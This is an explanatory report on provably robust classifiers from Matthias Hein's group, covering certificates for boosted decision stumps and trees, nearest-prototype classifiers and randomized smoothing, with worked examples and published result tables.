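# Matthias Hein's provably robust decision trees and nearest-prototype classifiers

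## What does it mean to prove that a classifier is robust?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or rows of medical measurements, into a fixed set of classes. It is adversarially robust if small changes to an input don't change the class it assigns, even when an opponent picks the changes. Researchers mostly test for this by attacking the classifier and counting how often they succeed. Matthias Hein, a professor of machine learning at the University of Tübingen, and his co-authors Maksym Andriushchenko and Václav Voráček have pursued a stricter standard, a mathematical proof, for one input at a time, that no change up to a stated size alters the decision. They have given such proofs for sums of small decision trees (2019) and for classifiers that compare an input with stored examples (2022), and have strengthened an existing kind of proof for classifiers that take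 a vote over noisy copies of an input (2023).

The problem is older than deep learning. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) traces it back to spam filtering, where the spammer rewrites a message until the filter lets it through. It drew much wider attention when researchers found that changes to an image too small for a person to notice could make the best neural networks misclassify it with high confidence.

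### Measuring a change

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to an input, chosen to make the classifier give a different answer. Researchers choose how small the change must be by specifying a *threat model*, the set of changes the attacker may make. This set usually contains every change of size at most ε, called the radius. A norm measures this size by turning a list of changes into a single number. This report uses three norms.

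Suppose an input has three features, and the attacker adds 0.3 to one, subtracts 0.4 from another and leaves the last alone. The ℓ1 norm of this change is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.7. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one feature, 0.4. If the threat model limits the norm to 0.45, the attacker may make this change under ℓ∞ but not under ℓ1 or ℓ2.

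With many features, the three norms of the same change can differ greatly. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with a value between 0 and 1. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1, an ℓ2 norm of 2.8 and an ℓ1 norm of 78.4. Changing one pixel from black to white gives 1 in all three norms. An ℓ∞ budget therefore favors a faint change spread over the whole image, while an ℓ1 budget favors a strong change to a few pixels. Hein and Andriushchenko describe ℓ2 changes as falling between the two, more spread out than under ℓ1 but still localized.

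Radii in different norms are therefore not comparable. A common ℓ∞ radius for MNIST is 0.3, which allows changes of Euclidean length up to 8.4. Published ℓ2 radii for the same images are more often around 1.5 or 2, yet they allow one pixel to change from black to white, which the ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 does not. All three norms are also rough substitutes for the desired requirement that a person would still see the same thing.

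### From one input to a proof

The *minimal adversarial perturbation* of an input x with correct label y is the size of the smallest change that alters the decision:

ε*(x) = min ‖δ‖, over all changes δ such that the classifier no longer assigns x + δ to class y and x + δ is a valid input.

If the classifier gets x itself wrong, ε*(x) is 0 by convention. For images, "valid" means every pixel value lies between 0 and 1, and tabular data can be rescaled to the same range. This requirement is called the *box constraint*. A *certificate* for x at radius ε is a proof that ε*(x) is larger than ε.

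Such a proof has to cover infinitely many changes, so it can't test them one by one. In a simple case, we can calculate the worst change instead. Suppose a classifier with two features computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.6 and answers "yes" whenever the score is above zero. The input (0.25, 0.5) has a score of 0.6. If an attacker may shift each feature by up to ε, the worst change lowers x₁ by ε and raises x₂ by ε, which reduces the score by 3ε. So no ℓ∞ change smaller than 0.2 can flip the answer, and the worst change of size 0.2 brings the score to zero. In ℓ2 the same reasoning gives 0.6/√5, about 0.27. In ℓ1 it gives 0.3, because the worst change alters only x₁, the feature with the larger weight.

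But that ℓ1 attack would push x₁ down to −0.05, which is outside the box. The attacker has to stop at x₁ = 0 and make up the remaining 0.1 of score by changing x₂, so the true ℓ1 minimum is 0.35. Hein and Andriushchenko solve this problem for linear classifiers in general, with and without the box, but it becomes difficult when the score is not linear.

### Bounds from two sides

The *robust error* is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets wrong, or that an attacker can make it get wrong within the threat model. In the notation above, it is the share of test inputs with ε*(x) ≤ ε. It equals the ordinary test error at radius zero and never decreases as the radius grows.

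When computing ε*(x) exactly would take too long, as it often does, researchers bound the robust error from below and above. An attack searches for an adversarial perturbation. If it finds one, the classifier is not robust at that input, which anyone can check by running the classifier on the perturbed version. A failed attack doesn't prove robustness, because a better search might still succeed. Counting the inputs that are misclassified or successfully attacked therefore gives a lower bound on the robust error. The upper bound uses certificates, which prove that particular inputs are safe. It counts every input without a certificate as an error, though some of these may be safe and the proof method too coarse to show it.

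Suppose a classifier gets 30 of 1,000 test inputs wrong, an attack flips 70 more, and certificates cover 800 of the rest. The robust error is then between 10% and 20%, because it is unknown whether the classifier is robust on the remaining 100 inputs.

Gaps of this size occur in practice. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) lists published results for MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3. One network, trained specifically to be easy to verify, has a lower bound of 7.95% and an upper bound of 19.32%. For the paper's own boosted trees, both bounds are 12.46%. Because they coincide, the result is exact for that test set, and no stronger attack or tighter proof can change it. The network may well be more robust than the trees, but its bounds are too far apart to settle the comparison.

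Some papers report errors and others accuracies. Subtracting from 100% converts one to the other, and an upper bound on error becomes a lower bound on accuracy, and vice versa. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and that have a certificate at the stated radius, so it equals 100% minus the upper bound on robust error. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, use accuracies. For a network called GloRob on MNIST, at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, they quote a certified accuracy of 62.8% and an upper bound on robust accuracy of 81.9%. The network's robust error is therefore between 18.1% and 37.2%.

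### Why neural networks resist exact answers

Much of the difficulty comes from the ReLU (rectified linear unit), a component of many networks that passes a number on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. If we fix which of the two cases holds for every unit, the network reduces to a linear function, and standard optimization methods can find the worst change. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case.

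Typical problems can be easier than the worst case. Reluplex, the algorithm that gives the paper its name, puts off splitting into cases for as long as it can, and in the authors' experiments many units never needed a split. The authors used it to prove properties of 45 prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLUs, for which naive enumeration would have to check 2³⁰⁰ combinations. These networks were about ten times larger than any that earlier methods had verified, but still tiny by the standards of image recognition.

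Verification tools have improved a good deal since then but have not closed the gap. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification an open problem. The team behind the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, contributed vision transformers, a type of image network, but kept them to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters because larger ones would be too hard to verify. The task is to prove, within 100 seconds per image, that ℓ∞ changes of 1/255, a single brightness step in an ordinary digital image, cannot alter the predicted class. Another team justified its benchmark by noting that a single instance can take several days. The competition includes one network with 138 million parameters, but some of its tasks let the attacker change only one pixel.

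One alternative is to accept certificates that are quick to compute but loose. Another is *randomized smoothing*, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most frequent answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) stresses that the method assumes nothing about the underlying network, which can be any size. However, the certificate holds only with high probability, and it applies to the vote rather than to the network itself.

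Many researchers proposed defences without proofs and tested them only against known attacks. These defences have a poor record, and Andriushchenko and Hein point to *gradient masking* as one recurring reason. Most attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input most reduces support for the correct answer. A defence can make the gradient useless without removing the adversarial perturbations, so the usual attacks fail and the classifier looks robust until someone tries a search that needs no gradient. In 2022 Voráček and Hein observed that attackers were still breaking defences from papers at the leading machine learning conferences, even though reliable attacks and testing guidelines were by then available. This is to be expected if researchers treat the error they measure under attack, which is only a lower bound, as the true error.

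### Turning to simpler classifiers

If exact answers are out of reach for large networks, it makes sense to ask which classifiers do allow them. Hein's group also had practical reasons to ask. Boosted decision trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, are a standard choice for tabular data such as patient records, and engineers value them for their accuracy, speed and readable rules. In 2019 there were almost no results on their adversarial robustness. In such data, changes to the input may come from a faulty instrument rather than an attacker, and a certificate also covers measurement errors up to the certified size. Classifiers that compare an input with stored examples are easy to inspect too, because one can look at the example that determined the decision.

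Simplicity alone does not make a classifier robust. By 2022 researchers had demonstrated adversarial perturbations for nearest-neighbour methods, kernel machines and decision trees as well as for neural networks. The advantage of a simple classifier is that its structure may make it possible to compute the worst-case change to an input.

This line of work starts with a 2017 paper that Hein and Andriushchenko wrote at Saarland University. It gave the first formal robustness guarantees specific to each input. Each guarantee is a lower bound on the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation, calculated by dividing the winning class's lead in score by the fastest rate at which that lead can shrink near the input. They derived the bound for kernel methods and for networks with one hidden layer, and described tight bounds for deep networks as a major open problem.

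The later papers each exploit a particular structure. In 2019 Andriushchenko and Hein used the fact that a *decision stump*, a tree with a single split, looks at only one feature, so the worst ℓ∞ change can be found for each feature separately and the effects added up. In 2022 Voráček and Hein studied *nearest-prototype classifiers*, which give each input the label of the closest stored point. The distances to the stored points determine how far the input can move before its label changes. In 2023 their paper *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints* applied the observation from the toy example above to smoothing. An altered image must still lie in the box, so the proof doesn't need to cover changes that would take it outside.

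Voráček's doctoral thesis, *Certified Adversarial Robustness With Domain Constraints*, which Hein supervised and the university accepted in January 2025, covers much of this material. It includes the guarantees for prototypes and three contributions on randomized smoothing: a fix for rounding errors, better performance in one setting, and faster certification.

Rounding errors can invalidate a proof that is correct on paper, because the theory of smoothing assumes unlimited precision and computers store numbers with limited precision. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2023) constructed a case in which the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.26 around a point although an adversarial example lies at distance 0.8. Their corrected procedure runs at essentially the same speed when the inputs take a limited set of values, as ordinary image pixels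 do. On the image classifiers they tried, it gave certificates very similar to those from the standard procedure.

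## How can boosted stumps and trees be certified and trained?

With two classes, a boosted ensemble decides by the sign of its trees' total output. If the classes are written as +1 and −1, the margin is the correct label times this total, and it is positive exactly when the classifier is right. Certifying an input means showing that the margin stays positive under every change the threat model allows. For stumps, Andriushchenko and Hein calculate exactly the lowest margin an attacker can reach. For deeper trees, they calculate a lower bound on it. They use both calculations in training.

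### The exact worst case for stumps

Each stump looks at a single feature, so we can group the stumps by the feature they use. The ℓ∞ norm limits each feature separately: an attacker who moves one feature by ε may still move all the others by ε. The lowest margin is therefore the sum of the lowest values that the groups can reach on their own:

min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of y·F(x + δ) = Σₖ min over |δₖ| ≤ ε of y·Fₖ(xₖ + δₖ)

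Here F is the total over all stumps, y is the label, and Fₖ is the sum of the stumps that split on feature k. Each Fₖ is a step function of one number and changes only at its stumps' thresholds, so checking one value on each step that the perturbation can reach is enough. Sorting the thresholds and walking along them with a running sum takes O(T log T) time per input for T stumps.

Take the input x = (0.6, 0.4) with label +1, a limit of 0.15 and three stumps:

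- Stump 1 gives −1 if x₁ is below 0.5 and +1 above.
- Stump 2 gives 0.5 if x₁ is below 0.7 and 0.2 above.
- Stump 3 gives 0.6 if x₂ is below 0.3 and 1.0 above.

The total at x is 2.5. The attacker can move x₁ anywhere from 0.45 to 0.75. The first two stumps add up to −0.5 when x₁ is below 0.5, 1.5 when it is between 0.5 and 0.7, and 1.2 when it is above 0.7, so the worst value is −0.5. For x₂, the range is 0.25 to 0.55 and the worst value is 0.6. The lowest total is −0.5 + 0.6 = 0.1, which is positive, so the input is robust.

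A cruder method takes the minimum of each stump separately and adds them up, which gives −1 + 0.2 + 0.6 = −0.2. This leaves the input undecided. Stump 1 reaches its minimum only when x₁ is below 0.5, and stump 2 only when x₁ is above 0.7, so no input can minimize both.

The exact method also gives the minimal adversarial perturbation. The lowest total can change only when ε grows enough to reach another threshold, so a program can try the distances to the thresholds in ascending order until the total is no longer positive. In the example, all three thresholds are 0.1 away, already within the limit, so a larger limit cannot lower the total and no perturbation of any size flips this toy classifier.

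### Training against the worst case

Applied to an ordinary ensemble, the certificate mostly reveals how fragile it is. On a breast-cancer dataset, normally trained stumps misclassified 2.9% of test inputs, but their robust error at ε = 0.3 was 98.5%. Andriushchenko and Hein therefore train on the worst case:

minimize Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(yᵢF(xᵢ + δ))

The sum runs over the training examples, and L is the exponential loss, exp(−margin). Because the loss falls as the margin rises, the largest loss occurs at the lowest margin, which the stump calculation gives.

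Boosting adds one stump at a time without changing the earlier ones. Once we fix the new stump's feature and threshold, we only have to choose its two leaf values. For any one change to the input, the margin is a linear function of these values. The worst-case margin is the minimum of these functions over all allowed changes, so it is concave. Applying a decreasing convex loss to a concave function gives a convex one, and the sum over training examples is also convex. Any local minimum is therefore a global minimum, and a simple numerical search finds the best pair of leaf values.

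Only a finite number of thresholds need to be checked, too. Moving the threshold can change the loss only when it enters or leaves the interval of radius ε around some training value, because only then can the attacker gain or lose the ability to push that example across. With n training examples, there are at most 2n positions to try, just outside these intervals. If neighbouring positions have the same loss, the method takes the middle one. Each position requires a pass over all n examples, and the full search takes O(n² T log T) time per feature. The method keeps the best stump across all features. That stump is the best possible addition to the existing ensemble, though the ensemble as a whole may not be optimal.

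### From stumps to trees

The output of a tree with several splits depends on combinations of features, so the worst case can no longer be found one feature at a time. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that deciding whether any input gives a tree ensemble a positive total is NP-complete, as verification is for ReLU networks. Their proof translates 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, into trees. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and solving it means deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. Each clause becomes a small tree that outputs 1 if the clause holds and minus the number of clauses if it fails. One failed clause outweighs all the others, so the total is positive only if every clause holds. A fast method for all tree ensembles would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem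 quickly.

Kantchelian and colleagues also gave an exact method that is often practical. They write the ensemble as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1. The variables represent which way each split goes and which leaf is active in each tree. A general-purpose solver finds the smallest change to the input that flips the decision, though it can take exponential time.

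Andriushchenko and Hein avoid the solver by returning to the cruder sum. They find the worst leaf the attacker can reach in each tree separately and add up the values of these leaves, which takes time proportional to the number of leaves. If the sum is positive, the input is certified. Otherwise, it may still be robust, like the input in the example.

Training uses the same bound. Each new tree grows from the root, one split at a time, while the earlier trees' contribution to each example's bound stays fixed. At each node, the algorithm picks the split with the lowest bound on the loss for the examples that can reach that node. An example close to a threshold can end up on either side, so it counts in both branches. Unlike in ordinary trees, a split that improves one branch can therefore make the whole tree worse by creating a bad leaf for an example that the other branch handles well.

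To fix this, the algorithm prunes the finished tree from the leaves upward, removing splits according to the bound for the whole tree. In the extreme case, only the root split remains and the tree is a stump. An optimally fitted stump can't raise the bound, because its leaf values could have been set to zero, which would leave the ensemble unchanged. Each new tree therefore lowers the bound on the robust training loss or keeps it the same. By convexity, this also holds if the algorithm adds only a fraction of each new tree, as is common to prevent overfitting.

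### The 2019 experiments

Chen, Zhang and colleagues had published the closest rival method a few months earlier, in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2019). It changes only how ordinary tree training scores a split. An attacker can push any training example within ε of the threshold to either side, so m such examples allow 2ᵐ arrangements. For boosted trees, Chen and colleagues check four of these and score the split by the worst: leave the examples alone, push them all left, push them all right, or swap their sides. This is fast enough for a dataset with 10.5 million training examples, but the true worst case may not be among these four, so the training loss is not guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

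NeurIPS reviewers objected that Andriushchenko and Hein's submission lacked a direct comparison with this method. The final paper includes one on eight two-class datasets, with trees of depth 4. The table gives the results as percentages. The robust errors are exact values from the mixed-integer solver, and the last column gives the fast tree-by-tree bound.

| Dataset | ε | Four-case splits: test error | Four-case splits: robust error | Tree-by-tree training: test error | Tree-by-tree training: robust error | Fast bound |
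|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 0.7 | 13.1 | 0.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 22.1 | 40.3 | 27.3 | 35.7 | 35.7 |
| Non-coding RNA | 0.025 | 10.2 | 24.2 | 6.9 | 21.3 | 21.4 |
| Digits 1 and 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 6.9 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Sandals and sneakers | 0.1 | 3.1 | 13.2 | 3.6 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| Signs: 100 limit and roadworks | 8/255 | 1.5 | 9.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
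| Signs: 30 and 70 limits | 8/255 | 11.5 | 28.8 | 13.8 | 20.9 | 21.4 |

The new trees have the lower robust error on all eight datasets. Some of the test sets are small. On breast cancer, their robust error is 6.6% (9 inputs) against 13.1% (18 inputs). On RNA, which has more than 270,000 test inputs, the difference is 2.9 percentage points. However, the new trees have higher ordinary test error on five datasets, and clearly higher on diabetes.

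For ensembles trained on the fast bound, it is never more than half a point above the exact robust error, presumably because training on the bound favours ensembles for which it is tight. It can be looser for normally trained trees. On the digits 2 and 6, the exact robust error of one such ensemble was 89.6%, but the bound was 100%. Stumps trained on the cruder sum were about as robust as stumps trained on the exact worst case, and training took about a quarter of the time. The exact calculation is therefore more useful for certifying robustness than for training.

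Adversarial training, which mixes successfully attacked examples into the training data, did worse on every dataset. On breast cancer its robust error was 27.0%. For neural networks, adversarial training usually gives better robustness under attack than training with provable bounds. Andriushchenko and Hein attribute the difference to how tight their bound is. They argue that there is little reason to minimize the lower bound on the loss that an attack provides if one can minimize a tight upper bound instead.

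The choice of thresholds helps explain why the robustly trained trees resist attack. In the ensemble for the digits 2 and 6, nearly all thresholds lie between 0.3 and 0.7. More than 80% of MNIST pixels are fully black or fully white, with values of 0 or 1, and a change of at most 0.3 can't move such a pixel across a threshold in that range. Normally trained trees often split very close to 0 or 1, where a tiny change can move a pixel across the threshold.

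With ten classes the bound is looser. The program compares the correct class's total with each other class's total, and the trees are up to 30 levels deep. On MNIST at 0.3, the exact robust error is 12.5% and the fast bound is 15.8%. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains clothing images, they are 23.2% and 25.9% at 0.1. The solver took 5.5 and 3.3 days to compute the exact values, while each bound took under five seconds. Chen and colleagues' trees had robust errors of 31.2% and 65.1%, but they were only eight levels deep, which may explain part of the gap.

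### Trees beside certified networks

Andriushchenko and Hein also compared their trees with convolutional networks trained for provable robustness. On MNIST, the trees' robust error was below the upper bounds of two networks, but a network by Gowal and colleagues did better than the trees, with an upper bound of 8.05%. On Fashion-MNIST, the trees' robust error of 23.2% was lower than the bounds of both networks compared, the better of which had a bound of 30.7%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the trees had a robust error of 74.7% at 8/255. Two of the four networks did better, and the best was again by Gowal and colleagues, at 68.0%.

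It is surprising that the results are close, because these trees decide by comparing individual pixels with thresholds. The authors concluded that certified networks were over-regularized, meaning the training that made them easy to certify also restricted them so much that they performed like much simpler classifiers.

If that was right, better training methods should have put networks ahead of the trees, and they did. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) reached a certified accuracy of 94.0% on MNIST at 0.3, with half the trees' robust error. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a 2022 network design called SortNet reached 40.4%, and 41.8% with extra training images from a generative model, compared with 25.3% for the trees. The networks' lead has thus grown from about 7 points to more than 16, so the parity of 2019 reflected the training methods of the time. The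 diagnosis has held up better, since even these networks have no certificate for more than half of the CIFAR-10 test images, a far larger share than ordinary networks misclassify.

Boosted trees are poorly suited to images. Andriushchenko and Hein used images because research on certified networks had no established tabular datasets. They point out that their ensembles can tell two traffic signs apart almost perfectly while ignoring nearly the whole image, and that shifting the images by a few pixels would ruin the performance.

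### Limits and later replies

One of the NeurIPS reviewers thought that training time quadratic in the number of examples could be prohibitive for huge datasets, since standard boosting software takes only O(n log n). In *Fast Provably Robust Decision Trees and Boosting*, Guo, Teng and colleagues (2022) reduced provably robust training to the same order. They count worst-case mistakes directly instead of using the exponential loss. Once the candidate thresholds are sorted, finding the best leaf values for each one takes constant time. On 18 datasets, their single trees classified an average of 78.0% of test inputs robustly, against 75.0% for single trees from the 2019 method, and were significantly better on 16 of the datasets. The comparison is not quite fair to the 2019 method, which was designed for boosting. Guo and colleagues report that their own boosted version performs better than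 or comparably to other provable methods, with the shortest running time.

Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, tested the 2019 method on six datasets, mostly tabular, against seven other ways of training tree ensembles. It had the highest or joint-highest robust accuracy on four of them. On a fraud-detection dataset cut to 10,000 examples, its robust accuracy was 78%, while an ordinary random forest had 77% accuracy but only 10% robust accuracy. But training took 2,823 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for Groot, a method that builds a random forest with robust splits and reached 76%. Exact certification was often faster for the boosted trees than for the forests, by up to a factor of ten, but this rarely made up for the longer training time.

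The certificates also assume continuous features, but tabular data often contains categories, such as account type. Gerlach and colleagues numbered the categories, which they acknowledge distorts the distances between them. A radius of 0.05 therefore has no clear meaning for these features.

The certificates also cover only the area around one given input. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) search the entire input space for pairs of inputs that differ only in chosen features, such as race or gender, but receive clearly different outputs. They estimate how many regions of the input space contain such an input, so the estimate describes the whole ensemble.

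The exact method for stumps depends on ℓ∞ because that norm gives the attacker a separate budget for each feature. Under ℓ1 or ℓ2, the features share one budget, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* that exact certification of stumps is then NP-complete. The attacker faces the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit. Each threshold crossing is an item whose weight is the budget it uses and whose value is the amount it lowers the score. If the limit is instead on the number of features changed, the problem is easy again, because one can rank the features by the damage each can do and take the worst ones up to the limit.

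For ℓ1 and ℓ2, Wang and colleagues divide the budget into small steps. They go through the features one at a time and record the lowest score the attacker can reach for each amount of the budget used. They round in the attacker's favour, so the result remains a valid certificate. In tests under ℓ1 on five datasets, the bound on robust error was at most 0.1 points above the exact value, and computing it was 40 to 120 times faster than using the solver.

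Robustness under ℓ∞ may not carry over to ℓ1. On the breast-cancer data, an ℓ1 budget of 1.0 lets the attacker move one feature across its entire range. With this budget, stumps trained with the 2019 ℓ∞ method had a robust error of 99.3%, compared with 95.6% for ordinary stumps. Training against ℓ1 changes instead reduced it to 35.8%. For trees of depth 5, the same switch reduced the robust error from 99.6% to 47.1% but raised the ordinary test error from 0.7% to 9.6%.

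## How far must an input move before its nearest prototype changes class?

A nearest-prototype classifier that stores the training examples as its prototypes is a nearest-neighbour classifier. Training can instead position the prototypes so that a few hundred per class do better than thousands of raw examples. To change the decision, an attacker has to move the input closer to some wrong-class prototype than to every right-class one.

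### Two prototypes, three guarantees

As an example, suppose the input is z = (0.1, 0), a right-class prototype is a = (0.2, 0.3) and a wrong-class prototype is b = (0.8, 0.1). The Euclidean distance from z to a is √0.10 ≈ 0.316, and the distance from z to b is √0.50 ≈ 0.707.

Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann (2020), in *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms*, derived a guarantee from these two numbers alone. If the input moves by r, its distance to a grows by at most r and its distance to b shrinks by at most r. The lead of a over b therefore falls by at most 2r, and the decision is safe until r reaches half the lead:

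(‖z − b‖ − ‖z − a‖) / 2 ≈ 0.195

This takes almost no extra computation, because the classifier has already computed both distances. Voráček and Hein later showed that the argument works for any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. But the bound is exact only if a single move can increase the first distance and decrease the second by the full length of the move. In Euclidean space, that requires z to lie on the line segment between a and b.

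Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, used the geometry of the boundary instead. The points equally far from a and b form a hyperplane, which in two dimensions is the perpendicular bisector of the segment between them. The distance from z to this hyperplane is

(‖z − b‖² − ‖z − a‖²) / (2‖a − b‖) = 0.4 / (2 × 0.632) ≈ 0.316

This is the first bound multiplied by (‖z − a‖ + ‖z − b‖) / ‖a − b‖, which is at least 1 by the triangle inequality. The factor is 1.62 here, and it is larger when the input is far from both prototypes relative to the distance between them.

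The nearest point on the bisector is (0.4, −0.1), which is outside the box. Voráček and Hein let the attacker move only within the box, where the nearest point on the bisector is (0.433, 0), at a distance of 0.333. With only these two prototypes, that is the minimal adversarial perturbation. Moving straight towards b would take 0.354, which contradicts the assumption behind an earlier attack on nearest-neighbour classifiers that the shortest route always leads towards a stored example.

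### Adding more prototypes

Suppose there is a second right-class prototype at (0.5, 0.2). The attacker now has to get closer to b than to both right-class prototypes. Within the box, the boundary between b and the new prototype is 0.5 away, so the attacker must move at least that far. In general,

ε*(z) ≥ min over wrong-class b of max over right-class a of ρ(a, b)

where ρ(a, b) is the distance z must move, within the box, to be at least as close to b as to a. In the example, the bound rises from 0.333 to 0.5. Half the difference of distances stays at 0.195, because (0.2, 0.3) is still the nearest right-class prototype.

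The bound comes from one pair of prototypes, and it is exact if no right-class prototype is closer than b to the nearest point on that pair's boundary. An attacker can then reach the class boundary by moving the input to that point. In the example, the point is (0.6, 0). Both b and the new prototype are 0.22 away from it and the old one is 0.5 away, so the minimal perturbation is exactly 0.5.

The test fails when the attacker has to reach a corner where several boundaries meet. Let z = (0, 0.5), with right-class prototypes at (0.6, 0) and (0.6, 1) and a wrong-class one at (1, 0.5). Each boundary is 0.30 away, but the nearest point beyond both is 0.49 away. To find such points, we solve a quadratic program for each wrong-class prototype, minimizing the squared length of the change under one linear constraint for each right-class prototype. The smallest change they find is the minimal perturbation.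 Wang and colleagues showed that this takes only polynomial time for nearest-neighbour classifiers, in contrast to ReLU networks and tree ensembles. If the attacker's budget is measured in ℓ1 or ℓ∞, the programs become linear.

The algorithm doesn't have to solve most of these quadratic programs, because it skips any wrong-class prototype whose lower bound exceeds the shortest perturbation found so far. Voráček and Hein ran the exact ℓ2 computation on an MNIST classifier with 400 prototypes per class. About a third of the correctly classified images needed no quadratic programs, and the rest needed an average of 1.8 each, out of a possible 3,600. The computation took about half a second per image.

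The choice of guarantee matters much more on this classifier than in the two-dimensional example. The mean radius was 0.39 using half the difference of distances, 1.86 using the hyperplanes, and 1.96 using the hyperplanes with the box constraint added. The exact mean radius was 1.99.

### Which combinations are tractable?

The distance that the classifier uses need not be the norm that limits the attacker. Voráček and Hein worked out the difficulty of finding the minimal perturbation for all nine combinations of the three norms:

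| Distance used by the classifier | ℓ1 attacker | ℓ2 attacker | ℓ∞ attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | NP-hard | NP-hard | polynomial |
| ℓ2 | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| ℓ∞ | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Euclidean distance is the convenient choice because it makes the boundary between two prototypes a hyperplane. The attacker's norm changes only how the distance to that hyperplane is measured. For the first two prototypes above, and without the box, the attacker must move the input by at least 0.25 in ℓ∞ or 0.333 in ℓ1.

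Under the ℓ1 distance, the boundaries between prototypes are no longer flat. An ℓ∞ attacker still has a separate budget for each feature, as with stumps, so an optimal attack moves every feature towards its value in the wrong-class prototype, stopping if it gets there. The same move is best against every right-class prototype, so the min-max bound is always exact. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker has to divide one budget among the features, which is again the knapsack problem, so finding the smallest move that changes the class is NP-hard even for a single pair of prototypes.

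With the ℓ∞ distance, the calculation is easy for a single pair of prototypes but hard when the pairs are combined. The proof turns each clause of a 3-SAT problem into a right-class prototype, placed so that an input in the box can be as close to the one wrong-class prototype as to all the others only if its features satisfy every clause. Finding the exact answer is therefore NP-hard in general, but the min-max bound is still quick to compute.

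### Training and the results on MNIST

Because the lower bound is cheap, it can serve as the training objective. Voráček and Hein move the prototypes by gradient descent to maximize

average over training examples of min(lower bound, R)

The cap R stops training from giving a few easy examples very large margins and the others smaller ones. For a misclassified example, the objective uses minus the distance to the correct side instead of the bound, so these examples also affect the prototypes. If they count as zero instead, the objective is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, from 0 to R. Training takes a few hours on a laptop.

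Saralajew and colleagues had used *generalized learning vector quantization* (GLVQ), an older method that minimizes (d⁺ − d⁻) / (d⁺ + d⁻), where d⁺ is the distance to the nearest prototype of the right class and d⁻ is the distance to the nearest prototype of a wrong class. Dividing by the sum stabilizes training, but the loss no longer measures a radius.

The next table gives the percentages Voráček and Hein report for MNIST under ℓ2 changes. PNPC is their classifier, and a dash means they give no figure.

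| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Certified at 1.5 | Certified at 1.58 | Certified at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNPC | 97.3 | 75.5 | 73.0 | 56.1 |
| GLVQ, certified exactly | 95.8 | 69.7 | 67.1 | 53.5 |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9 | 52.1 | 47.3 | 23.7 |
| GloRob (network) | 97.0 | – | 62.8 | – |
| Orthogonal convolutions (network) | 98.1 | – | 61.0 | – |
| LocLip (network) | 96.3 | – | 55.8 | – |
| Smoothing, noise level 0.5 | 98.7 | 81.8 | – | 0 |
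| Smoothing, noise level 1 | 93.7 | 62.7 | – | 44.9 |

The GLVQ row shows how much certified robustness depends on the method of proof. Saralajew and colleagues had certified 34.4% of test images at radius 1.58 for their classifier. The exact computation certifies 67.1% for the same classifier, so the earlier proof had missed nearly half of the robust images. Training on the better bound adds another 6 percentage points.

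PNPC has the highest certified accuracy of the deterministic methods, but it may not be the most robust classifier. All three networks in the table kept more than 73.0% accuracy under the attacks tried at radius 1.58, so their true robust accuracy could be higher than PNPC's. The figure for orthogonal convolutions comes from Voráček and Hein's own runs. They picked the best result over all training epochs and settings, which favours the network, but they had to pad the images to fit an architecture designed for CIFAR-10. With the lower noise level, smoothing certifies clearly higher accuracy than PNPC at radius 1.5, but its guarantee is only probabilistic, and it certifies nothing at radius 2.

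A Euclidean prototype classifier can be certified against several norms at once. Voráček and Hein allowed the attacker any change of size up to 1 in ℓ1, 0.3 in ℓ2 or 0.1 in ℓ∞, and PNPC's exact robust accuracy was 85.8%. This equals its accuracy against the ℓ∞ changes alone, so also allowing the ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes did not reduce it. MMR-Univ, a network trained for robustness in several norms, had a certified accuracy of 79.2% and an upper bound of 87.6%, so its exact robust accuracy could be higher or lower than PNPC's.

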